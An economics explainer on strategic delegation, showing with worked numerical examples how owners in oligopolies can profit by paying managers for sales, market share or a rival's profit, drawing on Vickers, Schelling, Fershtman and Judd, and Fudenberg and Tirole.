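# Strategic delegation and the competitive value of committing to objectives other than profit

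## How a firm could profit by giving up the pursuit of profit

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to an agent whose aims differ from one's own, in order to change how others behave. Economists study it mainly in markets with only a few firms, where each firm's earnings depend on what the others do. An owner in such a market who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by giving control to a manager who cares about something else. The formal theory dates from the mid-1980s, and the small example that opens Vickers's *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985) is a good introduction to it.

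Firm B has a market to itself. Firm A is deciding whether to enter. If A comes in, B's managers must either fight, say by slashing prices, or accommodate A and share the market. Entry pays A only if B does not fight. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating than by fighting, but B earns most of all if A never comes. Some invented figures, in millions a year, fit that ordering:

| Outcome | A's profit | B's profit | B's market share |
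|---|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| A enters, B accommodates | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| A enters, B fights | −2 | 1 | 80% |

We can solve the game by starting with the last decision and working back. If A has entered and profit-minded people run B, B earns 1 million by fighting and 4 million by accommodating, so it accommodates. A foresees this and enters, expecting to earn 4 million. Even if B has sworn to fight any newcomer, A has no reason to believe it, because once A has entered, the threat has failed and carrying it out would only cost B 3 million.

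Now suppose B's owner hires a manager and pays a bonus based on a score equal to the firm's profit in millions plus 0.2 for every percentage point of market share. If A enters, accommodating gives the manager a score of 4 + 10 = 14 and fighting gives 1 + 16 = 17, so the manager will fight. (Any weight on market share above 0.1 has the same effect.) A sees the contract, expects to lose 2 million if it enters, and stays out. There is no price war, and B's owner collects 10 million instead of 4 million.

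*Entry Deterrence and Strategic Delegation* develops the idea in a fuller model, in which owners reward managers for a mix of profit and market share and the managers then choose how much to produce. There too, the established firm may be able to keep the newcomer out, and when it does, it behaves exactly as a pure monopolist would. A firm alone in its market has a 100% share whatever it produces, so the market-share bonus would affect the manager's decisions only if A entered.

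Vickers concluded that when firms are interdependent, those that aim at profit do not necessarily earn the most. This is a problem for a standard defence of economic theory. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by the profits they realize, whatever their motives, and Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this kind of natural selection justifies treating firms as if they maximized their returns. But firm B realizes more profit because its manager is not trying to maximize it, so selection by realized profit could eliminate the profit maximizers.

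### The power to bind oneself

Vickers took the paper's epigraph from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had described the same device a quarter of a century earlier without applying it to firms. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling remarked that people hire thugs to collect extortion money and conspicuously give authority to a military commander of known temperament. In his account, they do both because the delegate will carry out a threat that they themselves might shrink from, or find unprofitable, once it had failed to deter, so it can even be rational to choose an irrational partner.

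Schelling also gave a numerical example with two players, Row and Column. Column moves first and Row replies. If Row chooses the reply, Column can predict it and makes the move that leads to an outcome worth 5 to Column and 1 to Row. Suppose instead that Row irrevocably hands the choice to a third party whose own payoffs make one particular reply better whatever Column does. Column's best move then changes, and leads to an outcome worth 3 to Column and 5 to Row. Even if Row has to fund the third party's payoff, which is 2 in that outcome, Row keeps 3, compared with the 1 it would have received by choosing the reply itself.

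In Schelling's analysis, all such moves consist of a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of its own payoffs. Hiring a manager who values market share is one way for Firm B to do this. Its owner could instead have signed an unbreakable contract to forfeit 3.5 million if the firm accommodated a newcomer. Accommodation would then have been worth 0.5 million and fighting 1 million, so A would still have stayed out.

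The idea goes back further, to the paradox in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In the essay's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows that merely saying "I won't go above sixteen" doesn't bind the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and must forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

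An agent can make a principal's commitment credible, as the bet does, in two ways, and the difference will matter for firms. The agent may have instructions that the principal cannot readily change, like a buyer whose board has authorized $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Or the agent may have incentives of its own, which Schelling illustrates with car insurance. A private motorist who threatens to go to court over a small claim is not very convincing, but an insurance company is more likely to go through with it because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

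Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself. Game theorists adopted the idea. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, who credit Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on being able to make firm commitments.

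### How rivals reply

In the entry example, A has only two choices. Firms already in a market adjust by degrees, so explaining how a commitment affects them requires a few more concepts.

Suppose two firms sell an identical product and choose at the same time how much to make, after which the market sets the price. This is called quantity competition, or Cournot competition. Suppose also that the price is 150 minus the total number of units on sale, and each unit costs 30 to make. If the rival makes 40 units, a firm that makes *q* units earns (150 − 40 − *q* − 30) × *q*, or (80 − *q*) × *q*, which is largest when *q* is 40. If the rival makes 60, the firm's best output is 30. The output that is best for a firm, given its rival's output, is called its best response, and here it equals 60 minus half the rival's output. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to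 the other. In this market's equilibrium, each firm makes 40 units, the price is 70, and each firm earns a profit of 1,600.

Now suppose one firm sets its output first and the other sees it before choosing its own. Economists call the first firm a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed the case in 1934. The leader knows how its rival will respond to any output, and it earns the most by producing 60 units. The rival then produces 30, the price falls to 60, and the leader earns 1,800 while the follower earns 900.

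The leader's gain combines two effects. If the rival had stayed at 40 units, the leader's move from 40 to 60 would have cut its profit from 1,600 to 1,200. This loss of 400 is the direct cost of the commitment. The strategic effect is the 600 that the leader gains when the rival cuts its output from 40 to 30. Overall, the leader earns 200 more, entirely because the rival produces less.

Sixty units is not the leader's best response to 30. Once the rival has settled on 30, the leader would earn 2,025 by cutting back to 45, and a rival who expected that would never have settled on 30. The leader profits because it cannot cut back. An owner can get the same advantage without moving first by appointing a manager who wants to sell more than the profit-maximizing amount, since that manager would not want to cut back. Ritz (2005) notes in *Strategic incentives for market share* that if only one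 of two owners can appoint such a manager, the manager in effect acts as a Stackelberg leader.

In this market, when one firm becomes more aggressive, its rival's best response is to become less so. Choices that work like this are called strategic substitutes. When firms compete on price, the rival's best response is often to become more aggressive too. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same time, which is called Bertrand competition. Let each firm's sales be 120, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and let production cost nothing. In equilibrium, both charge 40 and earn 3,200.

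If one firm commits to a price of 44 and its rival does not react, the firm's profit drops to 3,168. But the rival's best response is to raise its own price to 41, which brings the first firm's profit up to 3,212. When a change in one firm's choice moves its rival's best response in the same direction, the choices are strategic complements, and a commitment to restraint can raise profit, while a commitment to aggression lowers it. If the first firm committed to a price of 36, its rival would cut its price to 39, and the first firm would earn 3,132.

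The rival in this example makes no commitment and earns 3,362, more than the firm that commits. The first firm still earns more than it would have without the commitment, but it falls behind its rival. In the quantity example, the leader gained both in absolute terms and relative to its rival.

The kind of manager that is useful to a firm depends on whether firms compete on quantity or price. Sklivas (1987) found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, firms competing on quantity move towards the perfectly competitive outcome, and those competing on price move towards the collusive one.

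The direction does not depend only on whether firms compete on price or quantity, though. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), the working paper that sets out the distinction between strategic substitutes and complements, bases it on how more aggressive play by one firm changes what its competitors gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves. If that gain rises, the firms' actions are strategic complements, and if it falls, they are strategic substitutes. Either can occur with either kind of competition. Price competition gives strategic complements when demand is a straight line, as above, but quantity competition can give them too, for instance when a 1% rise in price always loses the same percentage of sales.

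Firms that post prices may still be competing on quantity. Kreps and Scheinkman's *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* showed that if firms first produce, then see each other's production and compete on price, the outcome is the same as under quantity competition, given mild assumptions about demand. A carmaker advertises prices every day, but its decisive choice may have been how large a factory to build.

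### Why a monopolist should leave its manager alone

If a single firm served the first market, where the price is 150 minus output and each unit costs 30, it would maximize profit by selling 60 units at 90 each, earning 3,600. If the owner paid the manager to raise output to 70, the price would fall to 80 and profit to 3,500. The owner would bear this direct cost with no offsetting gain, because there is no rival to reduce its output in response. Producing fewer than 60 units would also lower profit.

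In Ritz's duopoly model, too, the best contract departs from plain profit because of the slope of the rival manager's best response. If that slope is zero, the owner wants a manager who maximizes profit. This is the case for a monopolist, and for a firm too small for anyone in its crowded market to react to. Firm B in the entry example was a monopolist whose owner did gain from a share-minded manager, but only because B had a potential entrant to influence.

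### Drift, design and the nonprofit

Some managers have long pursued size at the expense of profit, and the usual explanation is that the owners have lost control of them. Managers enjoy running a large firm, shareholders are scattered, and watching a chief executive closely takes effort. On this view, the owners would stop managers from putting size ahead of profit if they easily could.

In strategic delegation, the owner deliberately creates the gap between the manager's goals and profit, either through the contract or by choosing a manager whose temperament will produce it. An owner who understood everything the manager was doing would still keep the arrangement. From outside, this can look identical to a manager simply following his own preferences, and even reading the contract does not quite settle which it is. Ritz quotes General Motors' compensation committee as having tied executives'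 bonuses for 2003 to market share as well as net income, which was plainly a choice by the board. But the committee also reported that management had recommended the "very aggressive" targets. Ritz takes this as some indication that the firm wanted to commit itself to aggressive conduct, though a sceptic could conclude that managers were being paid for what they already liked doing.

The firms in the theory of strategic delegation are ordinary companies whose owners want profit but whose managers pursue another objective, such as sales, market share or a rival's losses. A nonprofit organization is different because, although it may earn a surplus, it has no owners who can receive that surplus and hope to grow richer from its other aims.

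### Four conditions

Firm B's owner gained 6 million by appointing a manager who was willing to give up 3 million if necessary. Whether an owner can make such a trade depends on four conditions.

Giving up the pursuit of profit can raise a firm's profit only if rivals change their behavior in response. If A had already built its plant and could not recover the money, it might enter the market no matter who ran B. B's manager would then fight, and B would earn 1 million instead of 4 million.

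Rivals must also respond in a direction that helps. A firm that commits to high output wants its rival to cut back, but in a market of strategic complements the rival will raise its output instead. The rival may also have made its own commitment. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each able to make a final offer that binds as soon as it is signed. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are tied to incompatible positions and there is no sale. Firms A and B could reach the same deadlock if one's manager is bound to enter the market and the other's is bound to fight.

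Rivals must be able to see the commitment. If A does not know about the manager's contract, it expects B to accommodate, and it enters. Suppose B's owner thinks there is a probability *p* that A will learn of the contract and believe it. Appointing the manager then brings in 10 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 9*p*. Not appointing the manager brings in a certain 4, so on these figures the appointment is worth making only if *p* is above one third.

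The final condition, which may be the hardest to meet, is that nobody can undo the commitment quietly. Once A has entered, keeping the contract would cost B 3 million, so B's owner and manager could tear it up and divide the saving. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer. Betting with many people would help, because negotiating with all of them would be expensive. So would betting with an institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. Without some such obstacle, A has no more reason to believe in the contract than it had to believe in the original threat.

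## Rewarding managers for sales when firms compete on quantity

An owner can get a Stackelberg leader's advantage through the way a manager is paid. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which contracts owners would write if all of them understood this. (A first version by Fershtman and Judd had been in circulation since 1984, a year before Vickers's article appeared.)

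The game has two stages. Two owners first choose their managers' contracts, at the same time, and everyone then sees both contracts. The managers choose outputs, also at the same time, and the market sets the price. Each owner wants as much profit as possible. Each manager wants the highest score on the following formula, in which the owner chooses the weight α:

manager's score = α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

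The manager maximizes profit when α is 1 and revenue when α is 0. Paying the manager a salary plus a small fraction of the score leads to the same decisions as paying the whole score, so the profits below leave out the manager's pay.

Suppose the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximize profit, each firm's best response is 30 minus half its rival's output. Both firms then make 20 units, the price is 60, and each firm earns 20 × 20 = 400.

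### A manager who counts only part of the cost

Profit is revenue minus cost, so the manager's score simplifies to revenue minus α times cost. The manager therefore counts only part of the cost. If α is 0.7, a unit that costs the firm 40 counts as 28. A manager paid for profit plus a bonus of 12 for every unit sold would make the same decisions, and the argument is easier to follow in terms of this sales bonus.

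Suppose only firm 1's owner offers the bonus. If firm 2 makes *q*₂ units, firm 1's manager chooses *q*₁ to maximize (100 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − 28) × *q*₁. The best choice is 36 minus half of *q*₂, compared with 30 minus half of *q*₂ without the bonus. The bonus therefore shifts firm 1's best-response line out, so that firm 1 makes 6 more units at any given output by firm 2.

Firm 2's manager still maximizes profit, so firm 2's best-response line is unchanged, but its rival is now more aggressive. The only outputs that are best responses to each other are 28 for firm 1 and 16 for firm 2. The price is 56. Firm 1 earns 16 × 28 = 448, and firm 2 earns 16 × 16 = 256.

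If firm 2 had stayed at 20 units, firm 1's expansion from 20 to 28 would have lowered the price to 52 and firm 1's profit from 400 to 336, a direct cost of 64. Firm 2's cut from 20 units to 16 raises the price to 56 and adds 112 to firm 1's profit, so the commitment leaves firm 1 better off by 48.

The last unit that firm 1's manager produces reduces the firm's profit by 12. It sells for 56 and costs 40 to make, but it also lowers the price of the firm's other units. The bonus exactly offsets the lost profit, so the manager has no reason to cut output. This illustrates Fershtman and Judd's finding that, under quantity competition, a manager's marginal payment for production exceeds the firm's marginal profit.

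### When both owners offer the bonus

Firm 2's owner can make the same calculation. If both owners offer a bonus of 12, each manager's best response is 36 minus half the rival's output, and each firm makes 24 units. The price falls to 52 and each firm earns 12 × 24 = 288. In the table, firm 1's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 offers no bonus | Firm 2 offers 12 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 offers no bonus** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
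| **Firm 1 offers 12 a unit** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

If firm 2 offers no bonus, firm 1's owner earns 448 with a bonus and 400 without one. If firm 2 offers a bonus, firm 1's owner earns 288 with one and 256 without. So firm 1's owner does better by offering the bonus whatever firm 2 does, and the same is true for firm 2's owner. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both owners offer the bonus and earn 288 each, although each would earn 400 if neither offered it.

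Each owner's reason for offering the bonus therefore depends on whether the other owner offers it. An owner who is alone in offering it gains 48. When both offer it, neither gains compared with having no bonuses, but either would lose another 32 by withdrawing it.

The bonuses benefit customers by raising total output from 40 units to 48 and lowering the price from 60 to 52. With this straight-line demand, the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay is half the square of total output, so it rises from 800 to 1,152. Customers gain 352, while the firms lose a combined 224. If the firms had no power over the price, it would be 40 and output would be 60, so the bonuses move both price and output 40% of the way to those levels. Sklivas found a shift in the same direction in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*.

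### How large a bonus to offer

So far the owners have had only two options, a bonus of 12 or none. Now let firm 1's owner offer any bonus *s* and firm 2's owner any bonus *t*. Solving the two managers' best responses as before gives firm 1 an output of 20 + (2*s* − *t*)/3, at a price of 60 − (*s* + *t*)/3. Firm 1's profit is then

[20 − (*s* + *t*)/3] × [20 + (2*s* − *t*)/3],

which is largest when *s* = 15 − *t*/4.

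If firm 2 offers no bonus, firm 1's best bonus is 15. Firm 1 then makes 30 units and earns 450, while firm 2 makes 15 units and earns 225. Those are the profits that a Stackelberg leader and its follower would earn in this market. Firm 2's output is always on its best-response line. A leader reaches its most profitable point on that line by choosing an output, and firm 1's owner can reach the same point by choosing a bonus.

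The owner can set the bonus too high. If the rival offers none, a bonus of 30 a unit brings firm 1's profit back to 400, so the owner gains nothing. Paying the manager for revenue alone is equivalent to a bonus of 40 a unit, because the manager then ignores cost, and firm 1 would earn only 311.

The contracts a model allows can therefore change its conclusion. Sen and Stamatopoulos (2015) studied two firms with different costs whose owners could reward managers only for pure profit or pure revenue. They found equilibria in which one owner chose revenue and the other chose profit. Delbono, Lambertini and Marattin (2015), in *Strategic Delegation under Cost Asymmetry*, allowed any mixture of the two. In the only equilibrium, both owners reward their managers for a mixture of profit and revenue. The paper also proves that delegating is better for an owner whatever the rival does. With the figures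 used here, delegating raises the owner's profit from 400 to 450 if the rival doesn't delegate, and from 225 to 288 if it does.

When one owner sets a bonus of 12, the other's best bonus is also 12, because 15 − 12/4 = 12. Fershtman and Judd call this an incentive equilibrium, meaning that neither owner could earn more with a different contract, given the other's contract and the competition between managers that will follow. Each owner's best bonus falls as the rival's rises, so the bonuses are themselves strategic substitutes.

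More generally, let the price be *a* − *b* × total output, and let each unit cost *c*, which is less than *a*. With two identical firms, the results are:

| | No bonuses | Incentive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on profit, α | 1 | 1 − (*a* − *c*)/5*c* |
| Price | (*a* + 2*c*)/3 | (*a* + 4*c*)/5 |
| Each firm's profit | (*a* − *c*)²/9*b* | 2(*a* − *c*)²/25*b* |

Dividing one profit by the other shows that the bonuses cost each firm 28% of what it would have earned without them, whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *c*. The American Economic Review printed a one-page corrigendum to Fershtman and Judd's article in 2006, but the formulas here follow from the steps above and don't depend on the article's algebra. Delbono and colleagues derive the same weight and profit.

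Both owners would like to agree not to offer bonuses. In a single round such a pact would fail, because each owner could earn 450 by breaking it. But if the owners write new contracts every year, each might withhold bonuses for as long as the other does. An owner who broke the pact would gain 50 in the first year and then lose 112 in every later year, once both had returned to bonuses of 12. The pact holds if each owner values a dollar next year at more than about 31 cents today. A firm that expects to stay in business should meet this condition easily, so when the same few owners watch each other's contracts for years, they may well avoid the 28% loss.

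### Paying for output or for revenue

Economists often treat the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas as one, although their contracts differ. In Vickers's *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, the manager's objective is profit plus a bonus for each unit of output. Fershtman and Judd, like Sklivas, use a weighted average of profit and revenue. If each unit costs the same known amount *c* to make, the two contracts are interchangeable, because a weight of α on profit has the same effect as a bonus of (1 − α)*c* per unit. Delbono and colleagues show that the resulting outputs and profits are identical.

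However, the weight α can be a misleading measure of how far a firm has moved away from profit. A contract based on revenue works only by getting the manager to ignore part of the cost. If costs are low, there is little to ignore, so the owner needs a more extreme weight to get the same increase in output. The equilibrium weight is negative when *a* is more than six times *c*. If a unit cost 10 instead of 40 in the running example, the equilibrium bonus would be 18 a unit, and α would have to be −0.8 to match it. The manager would then lose pay when profit went up and gain even more from revenue, which looks strange even though the equivalent output bonus is quite ordinary.

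If production costs nothing, as is nearly true for some software, revenue equals profit. Basing a manager's pay on a mix of the two then can't make the manager more aggressive, but a bonus for each unit sold still can.

### Why the owner doesn't just order an output

The owner in these examples knows everything the manager knows, so Firm 1's owner doesn't need the bonus. The owner could work out that 30 units is the most profitable commitment against a profit-maximizing rival and write a contract that pays the manager only for making exactly 30.

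The dilemma would also disappear if both owners ordered their managers to make a fixed number of units. A manager under such an order will not cut back when the rival's manager becomes more aggressive, so the rival's owner gains nothing by committing to a high output. Each owner would choose the best response to the other's order, and both would order 20 units and earn 400.

Fershtman and Judd need some uncertainty in their model to explain why owners would leave the output decision to managers. Suppose that when the owner writes the contract, the unit cost is equally likely to turn out to be 20 or 60, and the manager will learn which before production starts. Suppose also that the rival makes 20 units. An owner who orders 20 units earns 800 if the cost is 20 and nothing if it is 60, an average of 400. A profit-maximizing manager will make 30 units when the cost is low and 10 when it is high,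 and earn 900 or 100, an average of 500. The owner therefore gains 100 on average by letting the manager decide, and can still use the contract to influence the rival.

But uncertainty also changes which contract is best. Fershtman and Judd found that uncertainty about costs, at the time when owners write contracts, reduces the departure from profit maximization, and that correlation between the two firms' costs increases it. The running example shows why. Let both firms' costs have an average of *m*, a variance of *v* and a correlation of *r*, and suppose that both managers learn both costs before they choose their outputs. If each owner maximizes average profit, and both firms produce in every case, the equilibrium weight on profit is

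α = (6*m*² + 6*v* − *am*) / (5*m*² + (4 + *r*)*v*).

If each firm's cost is certain to be 40, this gives the familiar weight of 0.7. If each cost is instead equally likely to be 20 or 60, the variance is 400, and the weight rises to 0.83 when the firms' costs are independent and to 0.80 when they always move together.

A manager who counts only 83% of the cost ignores about 3 when a unit costs 20 and 10 when it costs 60, so the contract encourages extra output most strongly when output is most expensive. If the two firms' costs are independent, a firm that draws a cost of 60 while its rival draws 20 still makes 5.6 units and sells them at 55.6, below cost. An owner who foresees this will choose a weight on cost closer to 1. If the two costs always move together, a high-cost firm's rival also has a high cost. Both firms make less, the price is about 65, and the extra output reduces profit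 less, so the owner can choose a stronger incentive.

Vickers's contract pays the manager a bonus for each unit of output, and that bonus is the same whether costs turn out high or low. With linear demand, its equilibrium level stays at 12 however uncertain costs are, again provided that both firms always produce. So in this example, the smaller distortion under uncertainty comes from paying the manager for revenue rather than output. Uncertainty gives an owner a reason to leave the decision to a manager, but it doesn't necessarily make the owner want a less aggressive manager.

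### From one firm to many

The same method works for any number of identical firms. In the general result, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, set out for comparison with their own model, each of *n* firms offers a bonus of (*n* − 1)(*a* − *c*)/(*n*² + 1) for every unit. (This takes *b* to be 1, as in the running example.) Here is what that means when *a* is 100 and *c* is 40:

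| Firms | Bonus per unit | Price without bonuses | Price with bonuses | Profit per firm without | Profit per firm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 12 | 60 | 52 | 400 | 288 |
| 3 | 12 | 55 | 46 | 225 | 108 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 50 | 42.3 | 100 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 3.5 |

The bonus is zero for a monopolist, highest with two or three firms, and then falls towards zero as the number of firms grows. When one firm makes an extra unit, its rivals cut their combined output by (*n* − 1)/*n* of a unit. The cut is zero for a monopolist, which has no rivals, half a unit when there are two firms, and nine tenths when there are ten. It holds up the price the firm gets for every unit it sells. In equilibrium, the bonus equals the size of the rivals' cut multiplied by the firm's own output. With two firms, that is ½ × 24 = 12, and with three it is ⅔ × 18,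 which is also 12.

When a firm in a crowded market produces one more unit, its rivals still cut their combined output by almost one unit. These cuts keep the price higher than it would otherwise be, but each firm sells so little that it hardly benefits. With ten firms, each sells about 6 units, and with a hundred, about 0.6. The sales bonus therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of firms grows.

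A small bonus can still reduce profits substantially, however. With ten firms, the bonus is less than half as large as with two, but it cuts each firm's profit by 88% instead of 28%. This is because, under the table's formulas, *n* firms with bonuses produce the same total output, at the same price, as *n*² firms without them. Ten firms with bonuses therefore produce as much as a hundred without them, while two produce only as much as four.

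A market with ten firms would probably not keep all of them if each earned only 3.5. If each firm also has a fixed cost of 10, the market can support 17 firms without bonuses but only seven with them. Customers still pay less with bonuses in this example, 41.2 compared with 43.3. The theory's predictions about crowded markets therefore depend heavily on holding the number of firms fixed, and the theory is more believable for two or three firms than for ten.

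### Firms that are not alike

Everything so far has assumed that the firms have the same costs. Delbono and colleagues found that the prisoner's dilemma, in which bonuses hurt both firms, still holds when costs differ moderately. *Strategic delegation under cost asymmetry revised*, a reply to their article, argues that it doesn't hold when the difference is large enough, because the more efficient firm is then better off when both delegate than when neither does.

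The running example shows this when firm 1's unit cost stays at 40 but firm 2's rises to 55. Without bonuses, firm 1 makes 25 units and firm 2 makes 10, the price is 65, and they earn 625 and 100. In the incentive equilibrium, firm 1's owner offers a bonus of 18 and firm 2's offers only 3. Firm 1 now makes 36 units and firm 2 makes 6, and the price is 58. Firm 1 earns 648, which is 23 more than without bonuses, and firm 2's profit falls to 18.

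An efficient firm sells more, so its owner has a stronger reason to pay its manager to sell aggressively. In this example, firm 1 earns more with sales bonuses than without them when its rival's unit cost is between about 53 and 60, the cost at which the rival stops producing. The limit that Delbono and colleagues placed on the rival's cost works out to 47.5 or less with these figures, so both results can be right. Two firms with similar costs would both gain from a ban on sales bonuses, but a firm with much lower costs than its rival might not.

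Timing can also make firms unequal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied a market in which all the owners first publicly set their managers' bonuses, and the managers then choose their outputs one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. They found that every owner offers a bonus except the one whose manager moves first, and that managers who move later get larger bonuses and their firms earn larger profits.

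With two firms, this reverses the usual advantage of moving first, as Kopel and Löffler had shown in 2008. Without bonuses, the leader in the running example makes 30 units and earns 450, while the follower earns 225. If the owners can offer bonuses, the follower's owner offers 20 a unit. The leader's manager knows that the follower will now produce aggressively, and so makes only 20 units. The follower makes 30, and the leader earns 200 while the follower earns 300.

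The leader's owner can't increase profit by offering a bonus, because the leading manager already takes the follower's reaction into account when choosing the most profitable output. The follower's owner can use a bonus to commit before the leader does, because the bonus is set before either manager produces anything. This earlier commitment matters more than the order in which the managers produce.

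### When demand is not a straight line

The formulas in this section also assume linear demand. Cornes and Itaya (2016), in *Alternative Objectives in an Oligopoly Model*, point out that most of this literature does the same, often assuming identical firms as well, and that this severely limits how widely its results apply. With other demand curves, there may be several equilibria, or the effect of changing managers' objectives may be unclear.

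Under certain conditions, there is only one equilibrium given the managers' objectives, even if demand curves and firms' costs differ. If one manager then becomes keener to produce, total industry output rises, whether the other firms respond by cutting back or by expanding. The conclusion that a sales bonus raises output and lowers the price is therefore fairly robust, much more so than the conclusion that the owner gains from it.

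For example, suppose that buyers always spend 100 in total on the product, whatever the price, so a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity sold by about 1%. Two identical firms that maximize profit earn 25 each. If one owner sets α at 0.7, as in the running example, the firm expands its output by 38%, but the rival cuts back by only 3%. The price falls by 15%, and the firm's profit falls to 24.2. No value of α gives this owner more than 25, as long as the rival maximizes profit. Near the equilibrium, a small change in one firm's output has almost no effect on its rival's best output, so the owner loses profit by committing to produce more and gains almost nothing from the rival's response.

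If a price rise always reduces sales by a smaller percentage than the rise itself, the firms' outputs are strategic complements near the equilibrium. The owner then does better with a manager who is reluctant to sell, as is usually true when firms compete on price.

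## Rewarding managers for restraint when firms compete on price

When firms compete on price, an owner usually does better with a manager who holds back on sales and keeps the price high, because the rival then has a reason to raise its price too.

Take two firms whose products are similar but not identical, and cost nothing to make. (Potters and Yang used this market in a laboratory experiment.) Each firm sells this many units:

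8 − its own price + 0.8 × its rival's price

A manager who maximizes profit charges 4 plus 0.4 times the rival's price. If both managers do this, both charge 6.67 and each firm earns 44.4. If the firms could agree on a price, they would choose 20 and earn 80 each.

### A manager who shares in the rival's profit

Suppose firm 1's owner scores the manager on 0.6 times firm 1's profit plus 0.4 times firm 2's. This is a relative-profit contract, which puts some weight, positive or negative, on the rival's profit as well as the firm's own.

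The manager now values a dollar of the rival's profit two thirds as much as a dollar of the firm's own. When firm 1 raises its price by 1, firm 2 sells another 0.8 units, and firm 1's manager now benefits from those sales. The manager's best price is therefore 4 plus 0.67 times the rival's price, where the multiplier was previously 0.4.

If firm 2's manager still maximizes profit, firm 1 charges 9.09 and firm 2 charges 7.64. Firm 1 earns 45.6, 1.2 more than before. Had firm 2 kept its price at 6.67, firm 1's profit would have fallen to 38.6. Restraint therefore directly lowers firm 1's profit by 5.9, but firm 2's price rise adds 7.1.

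Firm 2 gains much more, earning 58.3, because its rival has become expensive while its own price has risen only a little. As in the earlier example of price competition, restraint by one firm alone raises that firm's profit but leaves it earning less than its rival, here by 12.7. An owner who wants the most profit should accept this, but one who is trying to outgrow the rival, or whose investors judge the firm against it, might not. Firm 1's gain is also so small that a modest cost of setting up the contract would wipe it out.

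If both owners use the contract, both firms charge 12 and earn 67.2. In the table, firm 1's profit again comes first.

| | Firm 2's manager maximizes profit | Firm 2's manager has the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's manager maximizes profit** | 44.4, 44.4 | 58.3, 45.6 |
| **Firm 1's manager has the contract** | 45.6, 58.3 | 67.2, 67.2 |

As with sales bonuses under quantity competition, each owner does better by using the contract whatever the other does, but here both earn more than if neither used it. Delbono and Lambertini (2020) point out in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* that the owners' choice is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when managers set quantities but not when they set prices.

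A weight of 0.4 on the rival's profit is the best choice only if the rival's owner has chosen it too. Against a rival that maximizes only its own profit, the best weight is about 0.31, which gives firm 1 a profit of 46.1. When the rival's manager is also rewarded for firm 1's profit, that manager matches more of any price rise by firm 1, so restraint is more profitable and firm 1's owner chooses a higher weight.

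### Penalizing sales

Fershtman and Judd found the same reversal with a contract that does not depend on the rival's profit. When firms with differentiated products compete on price, the contract's weight on profit, α, is above 1 instead of below it. The weight on revenue is therefore negative, so for a given profit the manager earns less when revenue is higher. Sklivas found a matching result.

The contract works by changing the weight the manager puts on production cost, so the cost must be above zero. Suppose each unit costs 10 and demand is slightly higher, with 10 replacing 8 in the formula. Profits stay the same and all prices rise by 10. In the incentive equilibrium α is 1.29, so the manager treats a unit that costs 10 as if it cost 12.91. An owner could get the same effect by making the sales department buy each unit from the factory at 12.91. Each firm charges 9.09 above the actual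 cost of 10 and earns 56.2.

That is better for the owners than the 44.4 they would earn with profit-maximizing managers, but well short of the 67.2 they earn with relative-profit contracts. The difference comes from how the rival's manager reacts. Going back to the version without costs, suppose that both firms charge *p*, and that when one of them raises its price by a small amount, the other follows with *r* times that amount. The first firm's profit changes at a rate of 8 − 1.2*p* directly and 0.8*pr* through the rival's reaction. Its owner wants to go on raising the price until these add up to zero, which happens at

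*p* = 8 / (1.2 − 0.8*r*).

If the rival doesn't react at all, the formula gives 6.67, the ordinary price. A manager penalized for sales charges more at any given rival price, but still raises the price by only 0.4 when the rival raises its price by 1, which gives 9.09. A manager with the relative-profit contract responds with a rise of 0.67, which gives 12. If each manager matched the other's price rises almost one for one, the price would approach the collusive price of 20.

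An owner can use a contract to make the firm's manager more restrained, and also to make that manager respond more strongly when the rival shows restraint. This stronger response changes what the rival's owner wants to do.

### Tough and soft commitments

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole put the two kinds of competition into one scheme in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984). They asked how much a firm should invest before competing, compared with what it would invest if its rival could not react. An investment makes the firm tough if the behaviour it leads to lowers the rival's profit, and soft if that behaviour raises it. The scheme has four cases when the firm expects to share the market with its rival.

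| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tough** | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("puppy dog") |
| **Investment makes the firm soft** | Invest less ("lean and hungry") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

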